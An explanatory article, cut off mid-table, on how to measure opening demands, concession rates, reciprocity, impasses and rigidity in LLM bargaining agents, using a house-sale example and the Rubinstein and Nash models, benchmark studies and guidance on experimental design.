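# Measuring willingness to compromise and bargaining rigidity in AI agents

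## What is being measured when an agent bargains

Bargaining is how two parties who would both gain from a deal decide how to divide the gain. Economists and psychologists have spent decades studying how people bargain over things like houses and wages. AI agents, which are programs mostly built on large language models, now also exchange offers over prices and contract terms on someone's behalf. The person or organisation an agent negotiates for is its principal, and the other party is its counterpart, which may be another model, a fixed script or a human. Agents differ in how much they demand and how slowly they concede, and "firmness" is a neutral word for both. Measuring firmness requires precise terms, because everyday words like "tough" and "stubborn" cover several behaviours that can be told apart in a record of the offers.

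### A house with two limits

Suppose a homeowner will accept no less than $225,000, a buyer will pay no more than $235,000, and neither knows the other's limit. *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023) turned this scenario, a classroom exercise, into an experiment with paid human participants. Both sides saw the asking price of $240,000, a description of the house and the selling prices of three similar homes nearby. Each side earned a dollar for every $1,000 by which the agreed price beat its limit.

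Such a limit is called a walk-away point, or in economics a reservation value. It is the worst deal a party should accept, because anything worse is a loss compared with no deal. It depends on the party's outside option, which is what the party gets without a deal. Negotiation teachers call this option the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. In the exercise, the seller's alternative is to keep the house. If a second buyer made a reliable offer of $229,000, the seller's walk-away point should rise to that amount. The seller's role sheet also mentions that the owner once paid $155,000 for the house, but that price has no bearing on the walk-away point.

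The agreement range (commonly called the ZOPA, for zone of possible agreement) is the set of prices that both sides prefer to no deal, here the prices between the two limits, $225,000 and $235,000. The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, here $10,000, and the price only decides how the two sides divide it. At $228,000, the seller gains $3,000 and the buyer $7,000. A rival offer of $229,000 would shrink the range to $229,000–$235,000 and the surplus to $6,000. A rival offer of $237,000 would leave no price that suits both sides.

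A concession is a change in a party's own offer that makes it better for the counterpart. A seller who lowers an offer from $238,000 to $236,000 concedes $2,000, but repeating $238,000 in friendlier words is not a concession. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though the agreement range was not empty. If the seller stops at $231,000 and the buyer at $229,000, together they forgo $10,000 because their final offers were $2,000 apart.

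### Two games

Economists mostly reason about bargaining with one of two simple games, and experimenters have borrowed the rules of both.

In alternating-offers bargaining, one party proposes a price, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. There is no fixed last round. Delay makes an agreement worth less, which is usually expressed as a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, $1,000 agreed one round later is worth only $900 now. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that two rational players who know everything about each other have exactly one pair of strategies from which neither can gain by deviating at any stage.

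Suppose the seller proposes first and has discount factor d1, while the buyer has discount factor d2. Let x be the share of the surplus the seller keeps when proposing, and y the share the buyer keeps when proposing. The seller needs to leave the buyer only as much as the buyer could get by refusing and proposing a round later, so 1 − x = d2·y. Likewise, 1 − y = d1·x. Solving for x gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

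If both factors are 0.9, the seller keeps about 53% of the surplus and the house sells for roughly $230,260, a little above the midpoint because the seller made the first offer. If the buyer is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the seller's share rises to 71% and the price to about $232,140. The split follows from patience, and neither side's manner or resolve affects it. In a variant with fixed costs, the split is more extreme. If each round costs the seller $100 and the buyer $200, the seller takes the whole $10,000. If those costs are reversed, the seller gets $100.

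Alternating offers is one of the models at the core of most strategic theories of negotiation over time, as Dutta (2023) notes. It is an odd model for studying firmness, because in Rubinstein's solution the other side accepts the opening offer at once, so there are no concessions or impasses. Anything a measure of firmness detects is therefore a departure from the solution, which can arise because the parties do not know each other's limits or do not reason far enough ahead. People do depart from this solution. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave its players unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome, and that a bias toward refusing inequitable offers helped to fit the data.

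The other game, the Nash demand game, is older and comes from *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953). Both parties name their demands at the same time. If the demands fit within the total, each party gets what it asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose the seller demands $6,000 of the $10,000 surplus. If the buyer demands $4,000, the house sells for $231,000. If the buyer demands $5,000, there is no sale. If the buyer demands $3,000, both get what they asked for, and $1,000 goes unclaimed.

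Any two demands that add up to exactly $10,000 are stable, meaning neither party could do better by changing only its own demand. This is as true of $9,000 and $1,000 as it is of $5,000 and $5,000. So the demand game, unlike alternating offers, does not single out one correct level of firmness. A party's best demand depends on what the other side is about to demand.

### Four quantities in the record of offers

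An observer who knows every offer and both sides' walk-away points can work out four things about an agent. The opening demand is the share of the surplus the agent would get if its first offer were accepted. For example, a seller who opens at $232,000 demands 70%, and one who opens at $240,000 demands 150%, which is more than the whole surplus. The concession rate is how much the agent gives up from round to round. The acceptance threshold is the terms at which the agent becomes more likely than not to accept. The impasse frequency is the share of negotiations that end without a deal, counting only those in which a deal was possible.

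The four need not move together. For example, two invented seller agents, a high opener and a holdout, each face the same scripted buyer. The buyer raises its offer by $1,000 a round, up to $229,000, whatever the seller does, and accepts an asking price only if it is no higher than the buyer's next scheduled offer.

| Round | High opener | Holdout | Buyer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks $240,000 | asks $232,000 | $226,000 |
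| 2 | asks $234,000 | asks $231,500 | $227,000 |
| 3 | asks $229,000 | asks $231,000 | $228,000 |
| 4 | accepts $228,000 | asks $231,000 | $229,000 (to the holdout) |
| End | sale at $228,000 | refuses $229,000, no sale | |

The high opener is much firmer by opening demand, asking for 150% of the surplus against the holdout's 70%. The holdout is firmer on every other measure. It gave up $1,000 in the whole session, while the high opener gave up $11,000 in two steps. It also refused a price that would have left it $4,000 of the surplus, whereas the high opener accepted one that left it $3,000. Only the holdout ended in an impasse, though a single session can't show how often that happens. Combining the four quantities into one toughness score requires deciding how much each should count, and the ranking of agents can depend on that decision.

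The final price is an even poorer guide. Heddaya and colleagues had people bargain over the house either by typing numbers only (230 negotiations) or by talking over an audio link (178 negotiations). The average price was practically the same, $229,900 when typed and $229,800 when spoken, but the typed negotiations averaged 17.9 new offers and 11.3 exact repeats of earlier ones, against 6.1 and 1.6 in the spoken ones. They also reached agreement less often, 90.0% of the time against 97.2%. Part of the gap in repeats surely comes from the format, since a person who can only type numbers has no other way to say "no, still $232,000". A count of repeated offers can therefore be a misleading measure of firmness.

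### What firmness is easily mistaken for

Bargaining skill is the trait most easily confused with firmness, because both affect how much an agent gains. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* assumes equal skill when working out the division that two rational people would reach, but an experimenter cannot assume this. In the house experiment, agreed prices among people who could only type numbers had a standard deviation of $10,400. If every price had been between $225,000 and $235,000, the standard deviation could not have exceeded $5,000, so some recorded deals must have fallen outside that range, at a loss to one side. A seller who closes at $215,000 looks willing to compromise, but has more likely misread the task or mistyped a figure. Confusion can also make an agent look rigid, as when it refuses $229,000 because it has mistaken the asking price for its own limit.

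Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models bargain over the same house. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times. As sellers, three of the models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini) often revealed their walk-away price early, despite instructions not to. Once the buyer knows that the seller will accept $225,000, the price will probably end up near that figure however slowly the seller concedes, so a low price in such a negotiation is poor evidence that the seller concedes easily.

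Refusing a deal can also be correct. If the buyer's true limit is $220,000, the range is empty and a seller who never agrees has done what the principal needs. Raw no-deal rates mix such cases with real impasses. In *How To Overcome Negotiation Impasses*, an article published by the business-school accreditation body AMBA & BGA, the organisational researcher Martin Schweinsberg cites an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations in which 55% ended without agreement. That figure does not show how many of those buyers and sellers had any price in common. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning the limits, so the experimenter knows when a deal was possible.

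Even when an experiment assigns negotiators a positive agreement range, they may not both want a deal, as Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021) argue in *Negotiation Impasses*. They call an impasse wanted if both negotiators see a benefit in it, forced if only one does, and unwanted if neither does. They also found that the usual research tasks push people toward agreement. The house experiment did so by paying no bonus without a deal, which partly explains its 90% and 97% agreement rates. An agent told to maximise the same bonus has no good reason to prefer an impasse, but one told to "protect the client's long-term interests" might have a reason that the scoring leaves out.

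Hostility can also be mistaken for firmness. In *A deep dive into distributive concession making and the likelihood of impasses*, participants negotiated with a confederate of the experimenters who made concessions in set patterns. When the confederate's concessions shrank in value, participants blamed the confederate's character and grew angry, and more negotiations ended in impasse. The anger accounted for part of the effect. An angry refusal of $229,000 and a calculated one look identical on paper, but the refusal is hostile if the same offer would have succeeded coming from someone else, or from the same party with better manners. A party that refuses every lopsided split, whoever proposes it, has a high acceptance threshold, which is a form of firmness.

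### When firmness becomes rigidity

Rigidity is firmness that does not respond to leverage, information, time or the counterpart's moves. Firmness itself is often justified. A seller who holds at $233,000 because another buyer has just offered $232,000 is using a real advantage. If that buyer withdraws and the seller now needs to move within a month, a responsive seller would lower the price, so one who still holds at $233,000, in the same way and for as long, is rigid.

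A single negotiation therefore cannot reveal rigidity, because an observer sees only a seller repeating $233,000. Detecting rigidity requires comparing at least two negotiations that differ in one relevant respect, and the evidence for it is that the agent behaves the same way in each.

Shah and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind. They rewrote the instructions to make the seller or the buyer strong or weak, in six combinations, by varying their alternatives and time pressure. Weak buyers, for instance, had small children, a cramped apartment and no other house in view. In free conversation, with the details of the house supplied, leverage hardly changed either model's median deal. GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000, the buyer's best price, in all six combinations. GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000, at or near the seller's best price.

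The published buyer instructions, strong and weak alike, named $225,000 as the target price, so a buyer that opened there was partly following them. The models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and the results are better evidence of how to look for rigidity than of how current agents behave. Shah and colleagues also use "rigidity" for an index of how far an agent's concessions bunch into a short burst. Human buyers scored 0.64 on that index in conversation and the model buyers between 0.008 and 0.39. A high score is not rigidity in the sense used here, because a buyer can wait, concede all at once and still be highly responsive to leverage.

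Rigidity is not always a mistake. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta analyses a model in which two players make demands, as in Nash's game. If the demands clash, each player then chooses whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer and incur a penalty for backing down. A player facing a large penalty has good reason to hold firm. Whether an AI agent faces any such penalty depends on its situation, for example on whether it will meet the same counterpart again.

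### Why an impasse belongs to the pair

In Dutta's game, players disagree only if both stick. Either one could have prevented the impasse, so it is hard to say who caused it. The same is true of the invented holdout above, whose sale failed because it stopped at $231,000 and the scripted buyer stopped at $229,000. With a buyer willing to pay $231,000, the same offers would have earned the holdout $6,000, twice what the high opener earned.

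An impasse frequency is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the counterpart. For example, a seller agent that always demands $6,000 of the surplus might face three equally rigid buyers who demand $2,000, $3,000 and $5,000, and reach an impasse with only one of them. If all three buyers demanded $5,000, the same seller would reach an impasse every time. Self-play makes attribution even harder, because changing the model changes both the buyer and the seller. When GPT-4o-mini settles with its own copy at $225,000, the price alone doesn't show whether the buyer held firm or the seller gave in.

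## Choosing the task, the counterpart and the instructions

An experimenter can remove much of this ambiguity before the first offer by choosing what the agents bargain over, whom they face and what instructions they get. Each choice also raises or lowers measured firmness, so two careful tests of the same model can give different results.

### The task

A test can use one issue, such as price, or several. With price alone, every dollar one side gives up goes to the other, so the size of a concession is obvious. A second issue makes concessions harder to measure. Suppose an early moving date is worth $4,000 to the seller and costs the buyer $1,000. If the buyer agrees to the early date and cuts its price offer by $2,000, the seller is $2,000 better off and the buyer is $1,000 better off. Agreeing to the date is still a concession, but an observer who watched only the price would think the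 buyer had become less willing to compromise.

Tasks with several issues test the ability to find trades between issues as well as firmness. *PieArena* (2026), which ranks models on business negotiations, scores a single-issue service quote separately from a hiring case and a licensing case that each have several issues. In the multi-issue cases, weaker models improved a great deal with scaffolding, meaning extra software and prompts that structure a model's work. In another common format, used in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), two players divide books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and both score zero if they run out of turns.

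Bargaining over price alone is the better starting point for measuring firmness, but a second task is needed to see whether the result holds in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) compared three games across more than 30 models and found that differences in capability had more consistent effects in treaty bargaining than in dividing items or setting a shared budget.

The next choice is whether agents exchange only numbers or also write freely. Free text is closer to real use, but it is hard to score. If a seller writes "similar homes go for $233,000", that could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. To avoid this ambiguity, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gave agents separate commands for making a binding offer and for sending a message. *LLMs at the Bargaining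 Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) limited messages further. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, bargained over a price, and each message could only make an offer, accept, reject, counter or end the conversation. Each agent also wrote out its strategy, which the software removed before passing the message on.

A field for binding offers, with free-text messages alongside it, suits most tests. Comparing this setup with a numbers-only version shows how much the messages contribute. The rules should say whether an agent may withdraw a concession. In one negotiation from *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a buyer did this by lowering its offer from $480 to $475 and then $450, before later returning to $480. Banning such reversals makes the record tidier but hides a weakness in the agent's bargaining.

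Walk-away points can be public, private or known to only one side. When both are public, the experimenter can compare the price with Rubinstein's solution. Private ones are more realistic. Information alone can change the price substantially. Deng and colleagues tested agents that were instructed to hurry, with the seller always making the first offer. The seller took about 78% of the surplus when each side knew the other's walk-away point, but about 50% when only the buyer did. For the house with a $10,000 surplus, those shares correspond to prices of $232,800 and $230,000. A researcher who saw only the prices might conclude that the second seller was more willing to compromise.

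For most purposes, both limits should be private, and the experimenter should draw them at random and give every agent the same draws. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) did this for 216 people, language-model agents and purpose-built statistical agents. They all traded coloured chips from identical random starting positions, so no group could do better simply because it had drawn better chips.

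The side that makes the first offer tends to have an advantage. In *MERIT Feedback*, prices were lower on average when the buyer opened, and a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) also reports a systematic advantage for the opener. Role matters separately, since a model may be firm as a seller but soft as a buyer. In Deng and colleagues' experiments the seller always opened, so the results cannot show how much of the seller's advantage came from selling and how much from going first. Running all four combinations of role and opener equally often would separate the two effects.

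Finally, some cases should have no agreement range. If a deal is always possible, an agent that accepts anything has an impasse rate of zero and looks flexible. Deng and colleagues paired ten seller limits with ten buyer limits, so some cases had an agreement range and others did not. The agents closed about 92% of negotiations in which the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and about 5% of those in which it was below. The second figure should be zero, and it should be reported separately from the impasse rate.

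### Self-play, cross-play and scripts

In self-play, the model negotiates with a copy of itself. This is easy to run and needs no choice of opponent, but the model's concession rate counts twice because both sides share it. Suppose the first offers are $12,000 apart. A model that concedes $1,000 a round closes the gap with its copy in six rounds, and one that concedes $500 a round takes twelve. Against a script that always concedes $1,000 a round, the faster model still takes six rounds, but the slower one takes only eight. With a limit of ten rounds, the slower model would never reach a deal in self-play but would always reach one against the script.

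Self-play also can't show whether a model gets a larger share of the surplus than other models do. The two copies split the surplus in each deal, so the model's average share across all deals is exactly 50%, however firm it is. Self-play can still show whether the model does better as the buyer or the seller. Agreement rates in self-play may be higher than they would be against other models. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* reports that agreement is significantly more common when both sides come from the same model family, possibly because such models find each other's proposals easier to interpret. Self-play is the right test when both principals are likely to use the same model.

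Cross-play pairs different models, as would happen in a market. Bergemann and colleagues had five models play both roles against one another in 15,000 negotiations. This design can reveal effects specific to particular pairings, such as one model tending to draw its opponents into deals beyond their own limits. However, each result mixes two agents' behaviour. Averaging each model's results over the same set of opponents makes the comparison between models fair, but only for those opponents.

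Leaderboards often reduce all the pairings to one strength score per model. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* uses a Bradley–Terry fit, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on their two scores. One cannot tell from such a score whether a model does well against soft opponents and badly against firm ones, the pattern one would expect from a firm bargainer.

A scripted counterpart follows fixed rules that the experimenter knows and that are the same for every agent tested. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated counterpart of this kind so that differences in results can come only from the tested agent. A language model can still write the counterpart's messages, as long as the rules alone decide what prices it offers and accepts.

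A scripted counterpart may behave unlike anyone the agent will ever meet. Its rules also determine which behaviour gets the best results. An agent does better by waiting if the script raises its offer every round regardless, but by giving ground if the script concedes only as much as the agent does. A test with a single script therefore measures how well an agent's habits fit that script. Three or four scripts, including one that barely concedes, give a better picture, and the results should report any changes in the ranking of agents between scripts.

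Scripted opponents are best for comparing how firm different agents are. Cross-play better predicts how often an agent will fail to reach a deal in use, as long as the test opponents resemble the ones it will meet.

### Why the mix of opponents changes the ranking

Cross-play does not determine how much weight each opponent should get. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) used game theory to decide this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. Their agents bargained in pairs over items that each side valued differently. The agents were nine language model variants, simple rule-based strategies, and agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

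Smithline and colleagues then treated the choice of agent as a game in which each principal picks an agent and receives that agent's average payoff against the other principal's pick. They estimated these payoffs from the bargaining results and used them to compute equilibria, which are mixes of agents from which no principal could gain by switching. They judged the agents in that setting by regret (the loss from using an agent instead of the best available one), welfare (the total value both sides get) and envy-freeness (whether each side likes its own items at least as much as the other's). They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on resampled data.

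An agent's payoff can depend on how firm its counterpart is, as well as on how firm it is itself. Suppose two agents bargain over a $10,000 surplus. If both are flexible, they split it equally. If only one is firm, it gets $7,000 and the flexible agent gets $3,000. If both are firm, they fail to agree and get nothing.

| Share of firm agents among opponents | Firm agent earns on average | Flexible agent earns on average |
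|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5,600 | $4,600 |
| 40% | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| 60% | $2,800 | $3,800 |

The firm agent ranks first when 20% of opponents are firm and last when 60% are, although neither agent has changed. Adding a few more firm models to a leaderboard's roster could therefore reverse the order. At 40%, the two agents do equally well, so that mix is an equilibrium. A third agent that earned $3,500 on average against that mix would have a regret of $700. Listing the same model twice would change a plain average over the roster but not this result.

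In the experiment, two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, had the best trade-off between welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid rule-based strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is of historical interest. The result for Tough is still useful for designing tests, because a test with only accommodating opponents might never have revealed those weaknesses.

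Real principals choose agents for many reasons besides bargaining results, so an equilibrium does not predict which opponents an agent will meet. There can also be several equilibria. The invented example has another, in which one principal always sends the firm agent and the other always sends the flexible one. Results against each opponent are therefore worth reporting alongside results against the equilibrium mix.

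### How instructions set firmness

Most prompts for negotiating agents tell them how to bargain, often without the experimenter intending it. "Reach a deal" implies that ending without a deal is a failure, so a seller who accepts $225,001 at once has followed the instruction. "Maximise profit" encourages high demands but does not specify how much risk of an impasse is acceptable. "Be fair" suggests the midpoint of the agreement range, which the agent cannot locate because it does not know the other side's limit. It may split the difference between the current offers instead. If the buyer is at $226,000 and the seller at $240,000, that gives $233,000. If the seller had opened at $250,000, it would give $238,000, which is more than the buyer can pay.

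Deng and colleagues described their prompting as very light, but they told each agent that it was "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". In one comparison they dropped the word "patient" and told both agents that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price. With both limits public, the seller's average share rose from about 63% to about 78%. Softening both sides equally moved the price further from the middle and helped the side that made the first offer, as Rubinstein's solution predicts for impatient players.

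Instructions about mood also affect bargaining. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) told agents to be angry, happy or in some other emotional state while keeping the economic terms fixed. Happy buyers reached agreement most often, and angry buyers rarely did. Sellers also made larger concessions to angry buyers, so a seller's measured willingness to concede depended partly on the buyer's prompt. Evaluators therefore need to keep the counterpart's instructions as constant as the tested agent's, and publish both with the results.

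A neutral prompt states the role, the payoff from every outcome and the permitted actions, and gives no advice about how to bargain. For the house sale, the prompt could be: "You are selling a house for a client. If you sell at price P, the client gains P minus $225,000. If there is no sale, the client gains nothing. You may make an offer, accept the latest offer or end the negotiation." This leaves the agent to weigh a better price against the risk of losing the sale, which is the judgement the test is meant to measure.

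With such a short, neutral prompt, an agent may sometimes look soft because it has misunderstood the task. In early trials, Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated the minimum price as a target, so they added repeated warnings that it was absolute. Smithline and colleagues found that adding strategic guidance step by step reduced blatant mistakes. A comprehension check before the bargaining starts, such as asking what the client gains at $224,000, can detect misunderstanding without coaching the agent on how firm to be.

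No wording is perfectly neutral, so the experimenter should also vary it. Three or four paraphrases of the neutral prompt show how much results shift when only the phrasing changes. Versions that add "reach a deal", "maximise profit" or "be fair" show how far instructions can move the agent. Only the tested agent's prompt should change, not the counterpart's. If adding "maximise profit" raises the opening demand by 40 percentage points and switching models raises it by 10, a principal has more to gain from attending to the wording than from changing models.

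*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) ran every combination of its conditions equally often under fixed prompts, to isolate the model's contribution to the outcome. This is a sound way to compare models, but it only shows how they compare under those prompts. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that an attempt to reproduce an earlier negotiation benchmark found that results can depend on the choice of model and the configuration of the software framework. A test therefore measures the model together with its prompt and software.

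### How many negotiations to run

Impasses are fairly rare, so comparing their frequency takes more negotiations than one might expect. Suppose one agent's true impasse rate is 10% and another's is 20%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference that exists. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. With p1 = 0.10, p2 = 0.20 and their average p = 0.15, the number needed for each agent is

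n = [1.96·√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84·√(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

The two square roots are 0.505 and 0.5, so the bracket is about 1.41. Squaring it gives 1.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives 199 negotiations per agent. With only 100 per agent, the test would miss the difference about half the time. Distinguishing 10% from 30% takes 62 negotiations per agent, while distinguishing 10% from 15% takes 686.

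Only negotiations with an agreement range count toward the 199. Rounding up to 200 allows 50 for each combination of role and opener. If 68 negotiations without a range are added, they make up about a quarter of the total. The 199 is also only enough for a single comparison between two agents. Comparing six agents with each other involves 15 pairs, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the requirement to roughly 360 per agent.

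The calculation also assumes that the negotiations are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not. At the lowest randomness setting, a model may produce nearly the same negotiation every time. If 200 runs consist of 20 houses with ten runs each, and the correlation between runs on the same house is 0.3, they carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54 independent negotiations. Drawing 200 different pairs of limits and running each once is better, with the same 200 pairs used for every agent.

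The table below combines these choices. A condition is one agent with one prompt against one kind of counterpart. The table includes the round limit because the limit alone can change behaviour.

| Choice | Main test | Variation | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | Price only | Price and one other issue | Mistaking skill at trade-offs for softness |
| Offers | Binding offer field plus free messages | Numbers only | Counting a price mentioned in passing as an offer |
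| Walk-away points | Private, random, same draws for every agent | One side knows both | Mistaking an information advantage for firmness |
| Role and opener | All four combinations, equally often | None | Crediting the agent with the opener's edge |
| Agreement range | Present in about three quarters of cases | Narrow and wide ranges | Mistaking blanket acceptance for flexibility |
| Counterpart | Several scripts | Cross-play; self-play if both sides may use one model | Blaming one agent for the other's behaviour |
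| Instructions | Neutral prompt in several paraphrases | "Reach a deal", "maximise profit", "be fair" | Measuring the prompt instead of the model |
| Round limit | Same for all, stated in the prompt | Shorter and longer | Mistaking time pressure for willingness to concede |
| Negotiations per condition | 200 with a range, 68 without | About 690 with a range, to tell 10% from 15% | Missing a real difference |

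## Computing opening demands, concessions and rigidity from the offers

Each test negotiation produces a list of offers, from which simple calculations give measures of firmness. For example, suppose a buyer will pay at most $235,000 for the house and the seller will accept no less than $225,000. The buyer makes five offers: $226,000, $226,000, $228,000, $229,000 and $229,000.

### Opening demand and distance conceded

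For a buyer, the opening demand is

(buyer's limit − first offer) / surplus

and for a seller it is (first offer − seller's limit) / surplus. This buyer's first offer would leave it $9,000 of the $10,000 surplus, so its opening demand is 90%. A narrow agreement range inflates the figure. If the seller's limit were $233,000, the surplus would be $2,000 and the same first offer would be a demand of 450%. When the experimenter draws the limits at random, a few narrow ranges can dominate an average, so the median is safer.

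The buyer's concession at each move is its new offer minus its previous one (for a seller, the other way round). The four moves here are 0, $2,000, $1,000 and 0. The share conceded compares their total with the most the buyer could have given up without crossing its own limit:

(last offer − first offer) / (buyer's limit − first offer)

That is $3,000 out of a possible $9,000, or 33%. If an agent opens at its own limit, it has nothing left to concede and the fraction becomes 0/0, so those negotiations belong in a separate count.

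Accepting the other side's price is also a concession. If this buyer makes a last offer of $229,000 and then accepts the seller's price of $231,000, it has moved $5,000 in all, or 56% of the distance, but a program that reads only the offers would report 33%. Adding the accepted price to the list as the agent's last offer fixes this.

Adding up concessions and withdrawals separately distinguishes a buyer that lowers its offer and later restores it from one that never moves. Both have a net concession of zero. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* found such reversals especially in smaller models like GPT-4o-mini, and attributed them to an unstable sense of what to pay rather than to strategy.

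The share of moves without a concession is two in four, or 50%, for this buyer. Agents that concede the same total can differ widely on this measure. One of the scripted negotiators that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline concedes 10% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. Starting from $226,000, it would offer $226,900, $227,710, $228,439 and $229,095. Its final offer is within $100 of the invented buyer's, but it concedes on every move, so its share is 0%.

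Conceding a small share is not evidence of good bargaining, because among those scripts, the ones that conceded more did better on average. Counting failed negotiations as zero, the script that gave up 1% of the remaining distance each time took an average of 27% of the surplus, the 10% script took 29% and the 30% script took 39%. The 30% script also closed almost every possible deal.

### Reciprocity

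None of these measures uses the other side's offers. Suppose the seller makes the first offer in every round, asking $240,000, $240,000, $236,000, $234,000 and $234,000. The seller has then conceded $0, $4,000, $2,000 and $0 just before each of the buyer's four moves. The buyer concedes half as much each time ($0, $2,000, $1,000 and $0), and so holds still only when the seller has just done the same.

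A regression measures this pattern:

agent's concession = baseline + slope × counterpart's last concession + error

The baseline is how much the agent concedes when the counterpart concedes nothing, and the slope is how much more it concedes for each dollar the counterpart concedes. Here the baseline is zero and the slope is 0.5. If the seller's concessions had instead been $4,000, $0, $0 and $2,000, the slope would be about −0.41, because the buyer would have held after each of the seller's concessions and moved after each refusal. The buyer's opening demand, share conceded and share of moves without a concession would not change.

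Four moves are far too few for a reliable slope. An evaluator should pool the moves from all of an agent's negotiations and calculate the uncertainty by treating each negotiation, rather than each move, as an independent observation. The counterpart's concessions also have to vary, because the slope is undefined against a script that gives up $1,000 every round. Two agents that ignore each other but both concede faster near a deadline will appear to reciprocate. Including the round number in the regression reduces this error, and using a script that concedes random amounts at random times removes it.

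The regression can use dollars or percentages, and the two correspond to different kinds of imitation. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) sets out rules for building negotiating programs, with British Telecom's process for quoting prices to customers as its example. Its "relative tit-for-tat" copies the percentage by which the opponent moved, and its "absolute tit-for-tat" copies the amount, plus or minus a random adjustment. An averaged version uses several of the opponent's past offers. Suppose a seller comes down from $50 to $40 while the buyer is at $20. The buyer goes to $25 under the percentage rule and to $30 under the amount rule. For the house, the choice hardly matters. If the seller drops from $240,000 to $236,000, a buyer at $226,000 goes to about $229,800 under the percentage rule and $230,000 under the amount rule.

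### Concession curves that follow the clock

Other rules in the same model take no account of the opponent and depend on time alone. If t is the fraction of the available time that has passed, the buyer has by then covered this fraction of the distance from its lowest price to its limit:

F(t) = k + (1 − k)·t^(1/e)

The constant k sets the first offer, and e sets the shape of the curve. For a buyer who starts at $226,000 with k = 0, three values of e give the following offers.

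| Time passed | Boulware (e = 0.2) | Linear (e = 1) | Conceder (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $226,000 | $226,000 | $226,000 |
| 25% | $226,009 | $228,250 | $230,500 |
| 50% | $226,281 | $230,500 | $232,364 |
| 75% | $228,136 | $232,750 | $233,794 |
| 100% | $235,000 | $235,000 | $235,000 |

Faratin and colleagues call the late pattern, which occurs when e is below 1, "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to improve it. They call the early pattern, which occurs when e is above 1, "Conceder". They also give an exponential version of the curve, which for small values of e waits even longer before it moves. Shah and colleagues mistakenly reverse the two labels when they print the power curve. With e = 0.5, the buyer has covered only a quarter of the distance when half the time has passed, which is late concession. The mistake does not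 affect their results, which use a different curve.

These curves are meant for building agents and are less reliable for describing an agent from its offers. The invented buyer has covered a third of its distance by the fifth offer. If the deadline falls at the tenth offer, the curve through that point has an e of about 0.74, and the buyer is a mild Boulware. If the deadline falls at the twentieth, e is about 1.4 and the same buyer is a Conceder. Every curve in the family also reaches the agent's limit at the deadline, so no value of e describes a buyer who stops for good at $229,000.

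Agents can also mix rules. In an example from Faratin and colleagues, an agent gives its time-based rule three times the weight of its imitative rule. If the time-based rule suggests raising an offer by $1,000 and the imitative rule suggests $4,000, the agent raises it by $1,750. An evaluator who saw only the $1,750 could not tell how much of it was a response to the counterpart. This is another reason to include both the round number and the counterpart's last concession in the regression.

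### Sorting agents by whom they concede to

Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, measured how much negotiating programs conceded to two opposite kinds of opponent. They gave each program's best outcome a utility of 1. Let f be the utility the program would get from its opponent's best outcome, and m the lowest utility the program asked for at any point in the session. Then

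concession rate = (1 − max(m, f)) / (1 − f)

In the house example, with $225,000 as the buyer's best outcome and $235,000 as the seller's, f is 0. The invented buyer's highest offer, $229,000, gives an m of 0.6, so the buyer's concession rate is 40%. This is higher than the 33% above because it measures distance from the buyer's best possible price instead of the first offer. A buyer who opened at $229,000 and never moved would also score 40%. The rate therefore mixes the opening demand with later concessions, but it works across several issues and in negotiations that end without a deal.

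Baarslag and colleagues sorted negotiating programs into four types by whether they gave way to each of two opponents. One opponent, Hardliner, repeated its own best terms until time ran out, and the other lowered its demands steadily. Conceders give way to both, Competitors to neither, Matchers only to the opponent that also concedes, and Inverters only to Hardliner. The programs were seven entrants to a 2010 competition for automated negotiators, plus several textbook strategies. Each faced both opponents over a contract for bicycle parts and an agreement on tobacco control, in sessions of up to three minutes.

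| Program | Rate against steady conceder | Rate against Hardliner | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder (e = 2) | 0.63 | 1.00 | Conceder |
| Random offers | 0.97 | 1.00 | Conceder |
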